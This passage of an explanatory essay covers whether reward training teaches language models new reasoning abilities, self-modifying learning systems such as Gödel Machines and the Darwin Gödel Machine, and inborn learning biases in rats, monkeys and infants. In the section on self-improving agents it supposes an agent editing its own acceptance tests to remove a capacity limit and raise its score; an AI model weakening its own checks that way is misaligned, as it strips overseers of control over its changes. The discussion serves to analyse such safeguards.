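A model may almost never solve a long problem even though it often gets each step right. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model that succeeds at each of five independent steps 30% of the time gets all five right 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If its success rate on each step rises to 70%, it solves the full problem 17% of the time. Reward can produce this improvement without a single success on the full problem, because the model can practice the steps separately.

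They tested the idea on four invented systems of algebra that the models could not have seen. In one, each element is three letters, and combining two elements adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, wrapping round after Z. With A counted as 0, combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. The training problems had one operation each, and the test problems had two to five. Before training, the models failed many of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

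Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond the model's ability if it fails all 128 attempts, and by that definition training created new abilities. But a model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and would probably succeed within 1,000. Yue and colleagues would count the same change as more efficient use of abilities the base model already had.

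The difference in wording matters less for longer problems. On a problem with 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time succeeds once in 29 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts. Nobody would find a solution by sampling at the lower rate. Wang and colleagues accept that reward may not have taught the model any new facts, but a model that reliably solves such problems can do something that was previously impossible in practice.

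A model that has mastered individual steps may still not learn from reward to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained first on worked problems in modular arithmetic, then by reward on chains of three to five such problems. Reward training helped only if the worked problems had included some chains of two, even though the model could do the individual parts without them. This conflicts with a 2025 paper by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has. One possible explanation is that a model needs some experience of carrying a result from one problem to the next before any of its longer answers earn a reward. The models that Wang and colleagues used had probably gained such experience from ordinary text.

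Practicing the parts also made models from Meta's Llama family and Google's Gemma family worse at some single operations that they had previously done well. The training maximizes the average reward, so a large gain on one kind of problem can outweigh a loss on another.

### Help from a teacher

If a model gets no reward because all its answers fail, a few examples from outside may be enough for it to start learning. Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find which ones it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near that boundary, and the weaker model trained on those solutions before training by reward. The researchers repeated this three times with each of five models.

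The method raised the models' average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the five models failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts in a combined 538 cases. After training with the method, they solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where they had previously succeeded.

These gains are hard to interpret because the starting scores were so low. Three of the five models, including Qwen3-8B, solved no AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 20% on the same exam for the base version of Qwen3-8B. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish an answer or put it in the required format. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. Cai and colleagues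 also did not test the teacher's examples without reward training, so their results do not show how much each contributed to the gain.

Outside help can also be examples in the prompt. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two solved problems before half the training prompts at first, then gradually reduced that share to zero. They tested the method on Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. Their model had already trained on text about Q but solved none of the test problems on the first attempt. Ordinary reward training raised the first-attempt success rate to 5.0%, and reward training with examples raised it to 26.3%, although the test prompts contained no examples.

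The checker in that experiment also gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Ordinary reward training mostly taught the model to write valid code, which rose from 3% to 89% of its answers. The examples helped it write code that solved the problem. But Agashe and colleagues did not report how the original model would do with hundreds of attempts, so 0% may mean only that it rarely succeeded. When they used the method with another form of reward training, scores improved on three of five puzzle tasks but fell on the other two.

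These experiments show that a small amount of outside information can make reward training much more effective. They are weaker evidence that reward alone can make a model go beyond what it already does, because people or stronger models supplied the examples.

### Which tokens make the difference

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined what reward training had changed in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Training raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then sampled answers from the base model, but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

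The trained model normally began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to do the same, without any reward training, recovered 35% of the gain, so a good part of the improvement must have come from abilities the base model already had.

However, the remaining gain was hard to reproduce without the trained model's choices. Zhang and colleagues also used the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagreed, after the same opening word. This raised the score to only 14.7%. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points lowered the score to 4.5%. They also tried making the base model favor its likelier answers even more strongly. This helped on an easier test but gave no consistent improvement on AIME, which counts against the idea that reward training simply exaggerates the base model's existing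 preferences. (The sampling method had trouble with long answers, and 22% of its AIME attempts contained no final answer.)

The replaced tokens also show why the total probability of all correct answers, which pass@k estimates from samples, is a better measure of ability than the probability of one particular text. Answers in the mixed procedure had about 6,200 tokens, of which about 250 came from the trained model. In each of these places, the base model gave a different token a higher probability, so the replacement's probability was at most one half. The base model's chance of producing all 250 tokens itself would be below one in 10^75. But three-quarters of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, and many other texts would have solved the same problem.

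Given 256 attempts, the trained and base models each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect, while the mixed procedure solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, though its lead over the base model might be. So some of the choices the model learned in training help with more problems than the trained model's pass@256 suggests, perhaps because the mixed procedure keeps more of the base model's variety.

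Those who think reward training mainly brings out existing abilities can point to the 96% of tokens that still came from the base model, and to the effect of a single opening word. Opponents can reply that the other 4% changed the course of the answers, and that those tokens were not the base model's most likely choices. The results show that training taught the model to make better choices at particular points, and nobody has reproduced this with a simple rule. Zhang and colleagues say the results do not show that training created solutions the base model could not reach.

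### Small models and short training

All these experiments used open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, and only Yue and colleagues tested any above 14 billion. Training outside ProRL was often short, with 100 steps in the algebra experiment and about 450 in the main comparisons by Yue and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. They also expect that models might find new solutions if they could act repeatedly in an environment and learn from the results, instead of submitting one answer to a checker.

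The largest commercial models may behave differently, and outsiders usually cannot sample their base versions to check. The argument about groups of failed answers applies to a model of any size, but a stronger base model will have fewer problems on which every answer fails.

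## Systems that change their own learning rules

A training method such as GRPO stays the same throughout training, whatever the model learns. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, argued that a system able to rewrite its own training method could escape this limit only very slowly or by luck.

Raj considers an agent that can change its own code and use unlimited memory, but has no teacher. He proposes that, for any set of goals, an agent must start with certain pieces of information about its environment, which he calls *microconcepts*. If it has them, it can learn to reach the goals efficiently. If it lacks some, it must try changes before it can judge their value, as in evolution.

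He also estimates how long this would take. He assumes that the smallest agent that could learn as much as a person does in 25 years takes 400 million bits to describe (estimates of the useful information in the human genome range from 200 to 800 million). He also assumes that an improvement is always available within 30 bits, so each generation has to try about a billion variants. Reaching 400 million bits would then take about 13 million generations. Testing a variant means letting it live and learn, which takes 12.5 years on average, so the process would take about 170 million years even if all the variants in a generation lived at the same time.

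Raj presents his principles as hypotheses and doesn't prove them. His figure of 170 million years is so large mostly because the tests are slow. If each test took an hour on a computer, the same number of generations would take about 1,500 years. He also assumes that the agent starts with no information about its environment and that a trial reveals only how good one variant is. Gradient descent usually gets more from each trial, because the gradient shows how the error would change with every weight. Raj considers only slow evolution and blind search, so he leaves out gradient descent, although it fails when the gradient carries almost no signal, as with a hidden parity. He concludes that no AI system could pass some threshold and then quickly create a series of ever more powerful successors. His argument does not establish this for systems that learn from human knowledge and use gradients.

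### The level that does not change

Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that people can change their mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules, but that "the rules at bottom do not change" (quoted in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*). Nobody can make their neurons work in a non-neural way by thinking. He compared this to a program in the language LISP that rewrites its own code. The program changes itself at the level of the LISP code, but the program actually running is the interpreter, which treats that code as data. Turing resolved his paradox about learning machines in much the same way.

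Hofstadter argued that the fixed level prevents an infinite regress. A machine that needed a further rule permitting it to apply each rule could never start. The lowest rules are built into the hardware, so the machine can apply them without a further rule.

A fixed lowest level need not limit a system much. An interpreter for a general-purpose language can stay the same and still carry out any computation that a computer can. How the system comes to run one program rather than another matters more.

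### Learning how to learn

*Meta-learning* uses two loops. In the inner loop, a learner practices one task. In the outer loop, another learning rule adjusts something about that learner, such as its starting weights or step size, so that it does better after practicing the next task.

Suppose each task is to find a hidden number a, the learner's current guess is w, and its error is (w − a)². A gradient step of size α multiplies w − a by 1 − 2α. An outer loop that tunes α over many values of a will therefore push it toward 0.5, at which the learner solves every such task in one step. But if a new task has the very similar error 3(w − a)², the same step size multiplies w − a by 1 − 6α, which is −2, so each step doubles the distance between the guess and a.

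An inner learner can work without changing any weights. A recurrent network passes some of its activity on from one moment to the next, and can use it to keep track of what it has learned. Jane Wang and colleagues proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018) that the prefrontal cortex works this way. On their theory, dopamine signals about unexpected rewards slowly adjust its connections. After many related tasks, the activity circulating through those connections acts as a second, faster learning rule.

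They tested the idea by simulating classic experiments. In one, run by Harry Harlow in 1949, a monkey chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it, and then got a new pair. After many pairs, the monkeys needed only one trial with a new pair to learn which object to choose. The simulated network learned to do the same, and could still do it after the researchers froze its weights. In another simulation, the network revised its estimates faster when the better choice changed often, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

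Some evidence from animals followed in 2023. Ryoma Hattori and colleagues blocked changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while mice learned to choose between options whose rewards kept changing. Blocking these changes impaired the mice's improvement over many sessions, but it didn't stop mice that were already experts from learning within a session.

### Learning from the prompt

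Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. The outer loop is ordinary training to predict text. Documents are full of lists, tables and repeated patterns, so a model predicts better if it uses earlier items to work out later ones. Training on these documents produces an inner learning rule that nobody wrote.

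Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 how a transformer could carry out gradient descent on examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and asks for the output when the input is 4. One step of gradient descent on a single weight that starts at zero would move it to η(1 × 3 + 2 × 6), where η is the step size. With η = 0.2, the weight becomes 3 and the prediction is 12. A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without storing that weight. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, uses the products to weight the earlier outputs, then adds the results and scales the sum by η: 0.2 × (4 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 6) = 12. When the researchers trained small transformers of this kind on such problems, the networks came to behave much like gradient descent. It is less clear how far this describes large language models working with text.

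An inner learner gets its assumptions from the tasks it trained on. Suppose the outer loop uses only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. The best inner learner multiplies its odds in favor of the first kind by four after each head and divides them by four after each tail. If it is then given a fair coin that lands heads 52 times in 100 tosses, its odds are 4^4, or 256 to 1, and it predicts another head with a probability of almost 80%. With more tosses, its prediction will swing between 80% and 20% but never settle on 50%.

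Transformers can also fail to learn functions they were not trained on, though more varied training helps. Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on random linear functions with 20 inputs. Given examples of a new linear function, the networks predicted about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different linear functions used in training. With few functions, the network treated every new one as if it were one from training. Above a certain number, it could learn new linear functions.

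Learning functions outside the family used in training is harder. Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on several families, such as linear functions and sine waves. The networks were good at telling from examples which family a new function belonged to, but they did badly on functions that combined two families, or that were extreme for their family and rare in training.

The most varied training imaginable would include the output of every program. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approach this by training networks on the output of random programs. They showed that an ideal network with unlimited training would approach Solomonoff's predictor, which no real computer can match exactly. In practice, they had to stop the programs after a limited number of steps, and a transformer does only a fixed amount of computation per symbol. Larger networks did better,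 and some of their skill carried over to other kinds of generated sequences.

### A machine that needs proof

In meta-learning, the outer rule usually stays as its designers wrote it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that could rewrite that rule too. It starts with a program for acting in the world, which can be any ordinary learning method, and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine switches to a new program when the proof searcher finds one along with a proof that switching now would give higher utility than carrying on as before.

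A machine that keeps its current program can continue searching and might find a better replacement later, so a proof that switching now is better must cover those possibilities too. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. In one of his examples, a machine starts with a general-purpose method that needs a very long time to prepare, in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A short proof could show that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing the lever.

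The machine cannot change its hardware, including the clock and the part of memory that receives inputs. It can replace its axioms and its proof searcher, but only after the old searcher proves from the old axioms that the change is worthwhile. It must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time on many provable statements.

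Schmidhuber thought these restrictions should not worry us, because people cannot do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. But engineers constantly adopt changes because they worked in tests, without proof that they will keep working. His results are theorems about an idealized machine, with no measured performance. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that there was no feasible implementation until powerful language models became available, and the systems built since then test changes instead of proving them useful.

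### Discovering a learning rule by experiment

DiscoRL, a system from Google DeepMind (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*; project page *disco rl*), searches for better learning rules by measuring how well agents learn with them. It trains a population of agents in many environments. Each agent produces a probability for every available action and several predictions whose meaning nobody has specified. The learning rule is a separate network that takes what has happened as input and sets targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions to move toward. An outer loop adjusts this network's weights by gradient descent so that the agents learning from it earn more reward.

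Hand-written rules usually rely on predictions whose meaning the designer chose, above all the total reward to expect from a given situation. Whether a machine could find an alternative to such basic ideas was still an open question when Oh, Hessel and colleagues described an earlier version of DiscoRL in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). DiscoRL's predictions came to capture features of upcoming events, including large rewards and how random the agent's own choices would be.

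*Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the study, reports as the main result that the rule scored 13.86 on the Atari games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. The rule emerged from training on the same 57 games, so its success on other sets of games, including ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, is more telling. A version discovered in a more varied collection of 103 environments did better still.

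An automated search found a learning rule that beat those its designers could write. But people wrote the outer loop, which used a conventional hand-designed method to estimate how good the agents' actions were. They also chose the environments, the rewards and the form of the network that sets the targets. After the search, the rule stays fixed when an agent uses it in a new game.

### An agent that edits its own code

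For *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that rewrites its own program and tests the result. It starts with one coding agent, a Python program that passes instructions to a language model and lets the model use tools. At first the model has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.

Each round starts by picking an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it goes into the archive, and its score on programming problems affects its chance of being picked later. Over 80 rounds, the agents gained tools for viewing and replacing individual lines and passages. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and use a language model to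 choose the best one.

On SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks tried, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the run. Some of the gain on those problems was therefore probably luck, since the highest of many scores on a small test tends to be too high. But the best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which that run had not used, so the improvements were not limited to one test.

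Self-modification seems to have helped. When the original agent made all the changes to later agents, progress soon slowed. Keeping only the latest version also gave worse results, because one bad change made further progress harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, and a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout. The researchers ran the original and best SWE-bench agents with two other models to see how much the new code depended on the model it had been developed with.

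| Language model | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The new code helped every model, but it scored 59.5% with one and 33.0% with another. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits the system. The procedures for maintaining the archive and choosing parents also stayed fixed. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still performed worse than the leading commercial systems of the time.

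They also assumed that an agent that is better at programming tests will be better at improving itself. This is plausible because both involve editing code, but the Polyglot experiment was only a loose test of it, because o3-mini powered the agents during the tests while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote their code.

Some later systems address these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are, rather than by the agent's own test score. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 successor from Zhang's group, as going further by making the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and as achieving gains in several fields. The paper calls such systems fully open-ended.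 However, code outside the agent's control still has to run the edited procedure, and something has to determine what counts as a gain.

Developing a new language model does change the weights, and people still direct that development, but AI does a growing share of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised the work that counted as led by Claude. The figure doesn't show how much better the next model will be as a result, or how much sooner it will arrive.

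### When self-modification undermines learning

A learner that keeps changing itself can lose a guarantee it had at the start. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied the guarantee that, given enough examples from any distribution, a learner will probably do almost as well as the best hypothesis in its space.

For a fixed hypothesis space, this guarantee depends on a measure of capacity called the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the space can label in every possible way. A perceptron with two yes-or-no inputs has a VC dimension of three, because it can give any combination of answers to three of the four possible inputs but can't produce exclusive-or on all four. A guarantee for all distributions is possible only if the VC dimension is finite.

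Wang and colleagues extend this to self-modifying learners by combining all the hypothesis spaces a learner could reach under its own policy for accepting changes. They prove that the guarantee holds if and only if the combined space has a finite VC dimension. With a finite dimension, the standard theorem applies as though the learner had started with the combined space. If the dimension is infinite, then for any number of training examples there is a larger set of cases that the learner could come to label in any way, so the examples don't determine the labels of the remaining cases.

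Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. A program that computes one fixed function has a VC dimension of zero. But if it can look at the data and rewrite itself to compute any other function, it can fit anything, as a lookup table can.

In one example, a learner classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. The learner is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its own measure of success. The VC dimension, a measure of capacity, is d + 1 for degree d, so capacity grows without limit as the degree rises, even though each increase may look sensible on the available data. Changing the training method while keeping the same degree does not increase capacity.

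One proposed rule accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The new version must beat the old one on held-out examples by more than sampling error could explain, plus a fixed margin. Its hypothesis space must also stay within a capacity limit set before anyone looks at those examples. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least the margin. If the error rate starts at 30%, the lowest error rate possible within the limit is 10%, and the margin is one percentage point, the learner can accept at most 20 changes.

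This protection requires a lot of data. For a capacity limit K and n held-back examples, the allowance for sampling error is roughly √[(K + ln(1/δ))/n], where δ is the accepted risk that the allowance is too small. The formula contains a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. If the constant is one, K is 100 and there are 10,000 examples, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 10 percentage points. Both versions' scores could be off by that much, so the new version has to beat the old one by 20 points plus the margin. Reducing the 20 points to two would take about a million examples.

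A learner can still succeed without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often generalize well without a useful one. Strictly speaking, any computer with finite memory satisfies their condition. A gigabyte holds about 8 billion bits, so the VC dimension can't exceed about 8 billion, but a guarantee based on that number would require billions of examples. The theorem also assumes that examples are drawn independently from an unchanging distribution, which is often untrue for a system that acts in the world.

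The two tests protect a learner only if the learner can't weaken them. An agent that could edit the tests might raise its measure of success by removing the capacity limit. Wang and colleagues say that the tests must therefore be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or protected by a further test on changes to them. The last option leads to a regress that they don't claim to have solved. A designer could stop the regress by putting the tests at a level the agent can't edit, like the interpreter beneath Hofstadter's LISP program.

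### What a fixed outer rule still limits

A system that can replace all its software and run any program can in principle reach any computable answer, but it still has to find the right program, and its initial rule determines where it looks first. Schmidhuber's machine starts by giving every possible proof-finding program w a probability P(w). In phase i, it runs each program whose probability is at least 2^−i for 2^i × P(w) steps. The first useful rewrite may install a much better search, but the machine has to find that rewrite with its original search. Suppose the program that would find it needs 1,024 steps. If the program's probability is 2^−10, it gets enough steps in phase 20. By the end of that phase, the search has used at most about two million steps, which takes two milliseconds at a billion steps per second. If the probability is 2^−50, the program doesn't get enough steps until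 phase 60, which could take 73 years at the same speed.

There may also be a limit to how much a system can improve in one step. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models an agent that generates variants of itself and selects among them. If no variant can close more than half of the remaining gap between the agent's behavior and the behavior it needs, trying more variants makes a good improvement more likely but doesn't raise that limit. Closing 99% of the gap by search alone then takes at least seven rounds, however many variants the agent tries in each. Since each variant uses resources, it is often best to try only a few. At one learning speed, the best number is nine if a variant could close the whole gap, but three if it could close at most a fifth. The model assumes this limit, whereas people who expect rapid self-improvement think that each rewrite could make the next one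 larger.

Rewriting its own learning rules also can't give a system information about the world that it has never received. This part of Raj's argument holds even if his time estimates are wrong. Suppose a system must learn which subset of 30 bits determines a parity, and every subset is equally likely. After 20 examples, at least 1,024 subsets still fit, so no program has more than one chance in 1,024 of identifying the right one, however many times the system has rewritten itself. With 40 examples, switching from gradient descent to Gaussian elimination would be enough to find it.

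## Inborn limits on learning in animals and infants

Animals inherit their learning rules, and for much of the twentieth century psychologists assumed that these rules worked the same way in every species and for every task. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, Gregory Kimble claimed in 1956 that an animal could learn to connect almost any action it can perform with any stimulus it can perceive.

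In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats water flavored with saccharin, and each lick at the spout also set off a light and a noise. They then made some rats ill with a toxin or X-rays and gave others an electric shock. When they later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided only the taste, and the rats that had been shocked avoided only the light and noise.

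Every lick had produced the taste together with the light and noise, so a rat's experience could not show which cue predicted the illness or shock. Only an inductive bias could favor one cue over the other, and the bias depended on whether the rat had been made ill or shocked. Greater sensitivity to taste cannot explain this result, because both groups would then have avoided the taste. Nor can illness being a worse punishment than shock, because the rats that had been ill would then have avoided both cues more strongly.

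Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues. Rats that were shocked learned to avoid pellets by their size, while rats that became ill learned to avoid them by their taste.

Neither experiment had control groups. Domjan (2015) says in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that textbooks usually leave out this weakness. Illness might make rats wary of any unfamiliar taste for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, even if they had learned no connection. Domjan and Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects exist but wear off, the first within six hours and the second within five minutes.

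They then designed an experiment that these effects could not explain. Each rat had a single trial, in which licking produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste. The rat then received a shock, an injection that caused illness or a harmless injection. The next day, the rats that had received a shock were made ill, and those that had been ill received a shock, so that both groups had experienced shock and illness. In a test four days later, rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock and a taste that had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned to associate light with illness or taste with shock.

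Adult rats might have learned from their own meals to link taste with illness rather than with shock, since food often affects the stomach and seldom hurts the skin. Domjan and a colleague therefore tested one-day-old rats, using the feel of a cardboard floor instead of a light because the pups' eyes were still closed. The pups came to avoid only the taste after illness and only the floor after shock, a difference that experience after birth can hardly explain.

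Adult rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later, but the pups learned only if the injection came immediately after the taste. A delay of 30 minutes was too long. An inborn learning rule can therefore change as an animal matures. The bias can also be overcome, since other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste followed by shock, though under very different conditions.

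### Instinctive drift

The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, found that animals could also lose a habit while still being rewarded for it. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows, advertisements and displays. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each portion of food. At first the pigs worked quickly. After some weeks or months they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made this behavior worse.

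A raccoon had similar trouble putting two coins in a box. It spent minutes rubbing them together, much as raccoons rub the shell off a crayfish. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*, because each species' natural way of handling food replaced the trained behavior.

More training normally weakens a bias, but here it made the bias stronger. A learner that only strengthened rewarded actions should have got faster, since rubbing and rooting delayed the food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) suggested that the process resembled the learning in Pavlov's experiments, in which a dog learns to salivate at a signal that food is coming. On this reading, the pig learned that coins come before food and began treating them like food, so the animals had at least two learning rules and the trainers were using only one.

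### Preparedness

Martin Seligman proposed in 1970 that evolution has prepared animals to learn some associations, left them unprepared for others, and "contraprepared" them for a third group, which they learn only with great difficulty or not at all. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Seligman (1980) traced the idea to a steak dinner in 1966. About six hours after eating béarnaise sauce, he became violently sick, and the sauce tasted foul to him for at least the next 13 years. He did not come to dislike the steak or the white plates. His aversion to the sauce persisted even after he learned that he had probably caught stomach flu.

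According to Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness*, an association's place on Seligman's scale depends on how much training an animal needs to learn it. Calling an association "prepared" therefore means that an animal learns it quickly, but cannot explain why. An explanation needs separate evidence, such as the tests on day-old rats, or a prediction from how a species lives. Rozin and Kalat (1971) took the second approach and argued that rats have specially adapted mechanisms for learning about food. Seligman had hoped that other researchers would look for such differences between species and ways of life, and he considered his much-cited article a failure because most of them kept looking for similarities.

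### Patterns of activity that monkeys can produce

Behavior alone does not show what in the brain makes some things harder to learn than others. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested one possible cause directly. They recorded activity from 85 to 91 electrodes at a time in the motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys used a brain-computer interface to steer a cursor to targets on a screen. The researchers chose the formula, or *mapping*, that converted neural activity into cursor movement, so they knew exactly which patterns of activity would move the cursor to a target.

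The activity at any moment can be plotted as a point in a space with about 90 dimensions, one for each firing rate. Neurons share inputs and influence one another, so their rates vary together and the points occupy only part of the space. At the start of each day, Sadtler and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few common influences behind many measurements, to identify ten dimensions that captured most of this shared variation. They called this ten-dimensional space the *intrinsic manifold*.

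For example, suppose a monkey controls a cursor with two neurons that naturally fire at the same rate, so their patterns include (5, 5) and (20, 20) but never (5, 20). The cursor moves right when the total rate is high and left when it is low. If a new mapping reverses the directions, the monkey can use its old patterns to move the cursor the opposite way. But if the new mapping depends on the difference between the two rates, every natural pattern gives zero and the cursor stays still. To move it, the monkey must make the two neurons fire at different rates.

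In the experiment, a monkey first used a mapping that came easily to it, and the researchers then switched to a new one for 400 or 600 attempts. The monkeys could master some new mappings by reusing natural patterns, while others required patterns outside the manifold. Within a single session, the monkeys regained good control with the mappings that used natural patterns, but most of their difficulty with the outside-manifold mappings remained. When the researchers restored the original mapping, monkeys that had just learned a mapping based on natural patterns were briefly clumsy, as people are when they take off distorting glasses. They were not clumsy after an outside-manifold mapping, which suggests that they had learned little.

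Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of mapping for how much they disrupted performance at first, how far they were from the original, and how much individual neurons would have to change. The main remaining difference was whether the solution used natural combinations of activity. In a press release from NICHD, the US child-health institute that helped fund the work, study co-leader Aaron Batista described the result as a limit on the speed of learning.

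Monkeys can learn a mapping outside the manifold, but slowly. In 2019 Emily Oby, Batista and colleagues reported 15 experiments in which monkeys practiced such a mapping for 6 to 16 days. By the end, the monkeys had learned about as much as they usually did in one day with a mapping inside the manifold. They did this by producing new patterns of neural activity that moved the cursor. The researchers usually had to introduce the outside mapping in small steps, because practice with the full version gave inconsistent results. Networks trained on hidden parities needed similar help with the intermediate steps.

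The order of neural activity patterns may be harder to change. When a monkey moves a cursor from A to B and back, the activity on the way back is not simply the outward sequence in reverse. In a 2025 study, Oby and colleagues gave monkeys a view of the cursor that made this difference visible, then challenged them to produce a natural sequence backwards. The monkeys could not do it, even when rewarded for keeping the cursor within a path that led the other way. A likely reason is that each pattern helps cause the next through the connections between neurons, so the connections that produce a sequence in one direction work against its reversal.

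This limit may still not be absolute. The monkeys practiced for hours, not the days that had made new patterns possible. Learning can change connections, and a single session cannot show that no amount of practice would change them in the required way. Even if longer practice could overcome it, the limit would still matter when a monkey has only hours to solve a problem.

### The genomic bottleneck

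Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, argued in 2019 that the size of the genome limits what evolution can build into a large brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. If each makes 1,000 connections, there are 100 trillion connections, and specifying the target of each one takes about 37 bits. A complete list would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Not all of the genome's capacity is available for describing these connections, because much of it has other uses or none.

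The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which take only about 60,000 bits to list, and its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it must contain compact rules for growing one. A rule such as "connect to the nearest cells of type B" is short but can determine billions of connections. Convolutional networks also define many connections compactly, by applying the same nine weights at every position in an image.

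Zador called this restriction the *genomic bottleneck*. He thinks it may help animals, because short rules cannot store the details of one environment and must capture something more general. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks. They gave each unit of a large network a short label and trained a much smaller network to calculate every connection from the labels of the two units it joined. The small network thus described the large one in a form compressed by several orders of magnitude. Before any further training, large networks built from such descriptions could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. But the researchers had found the descriptions by training on the task, just as evolution can put into a genome only what was selected in earlier generations.

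The genome is too small to list the connections of an adult human brain, but this limit does not settle how much knowledge its compact rules contain. They might describe little more than a good general learning method, or they might build circuits that already represent the world as made of solid objects.

### Core knowledge in infants

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, takes the second view. Her *core knowledge* hypothesis holds that infants start with a few specialized systems for objects, agents, number and space, that many other animals share these systems, and that later learning builds on them.

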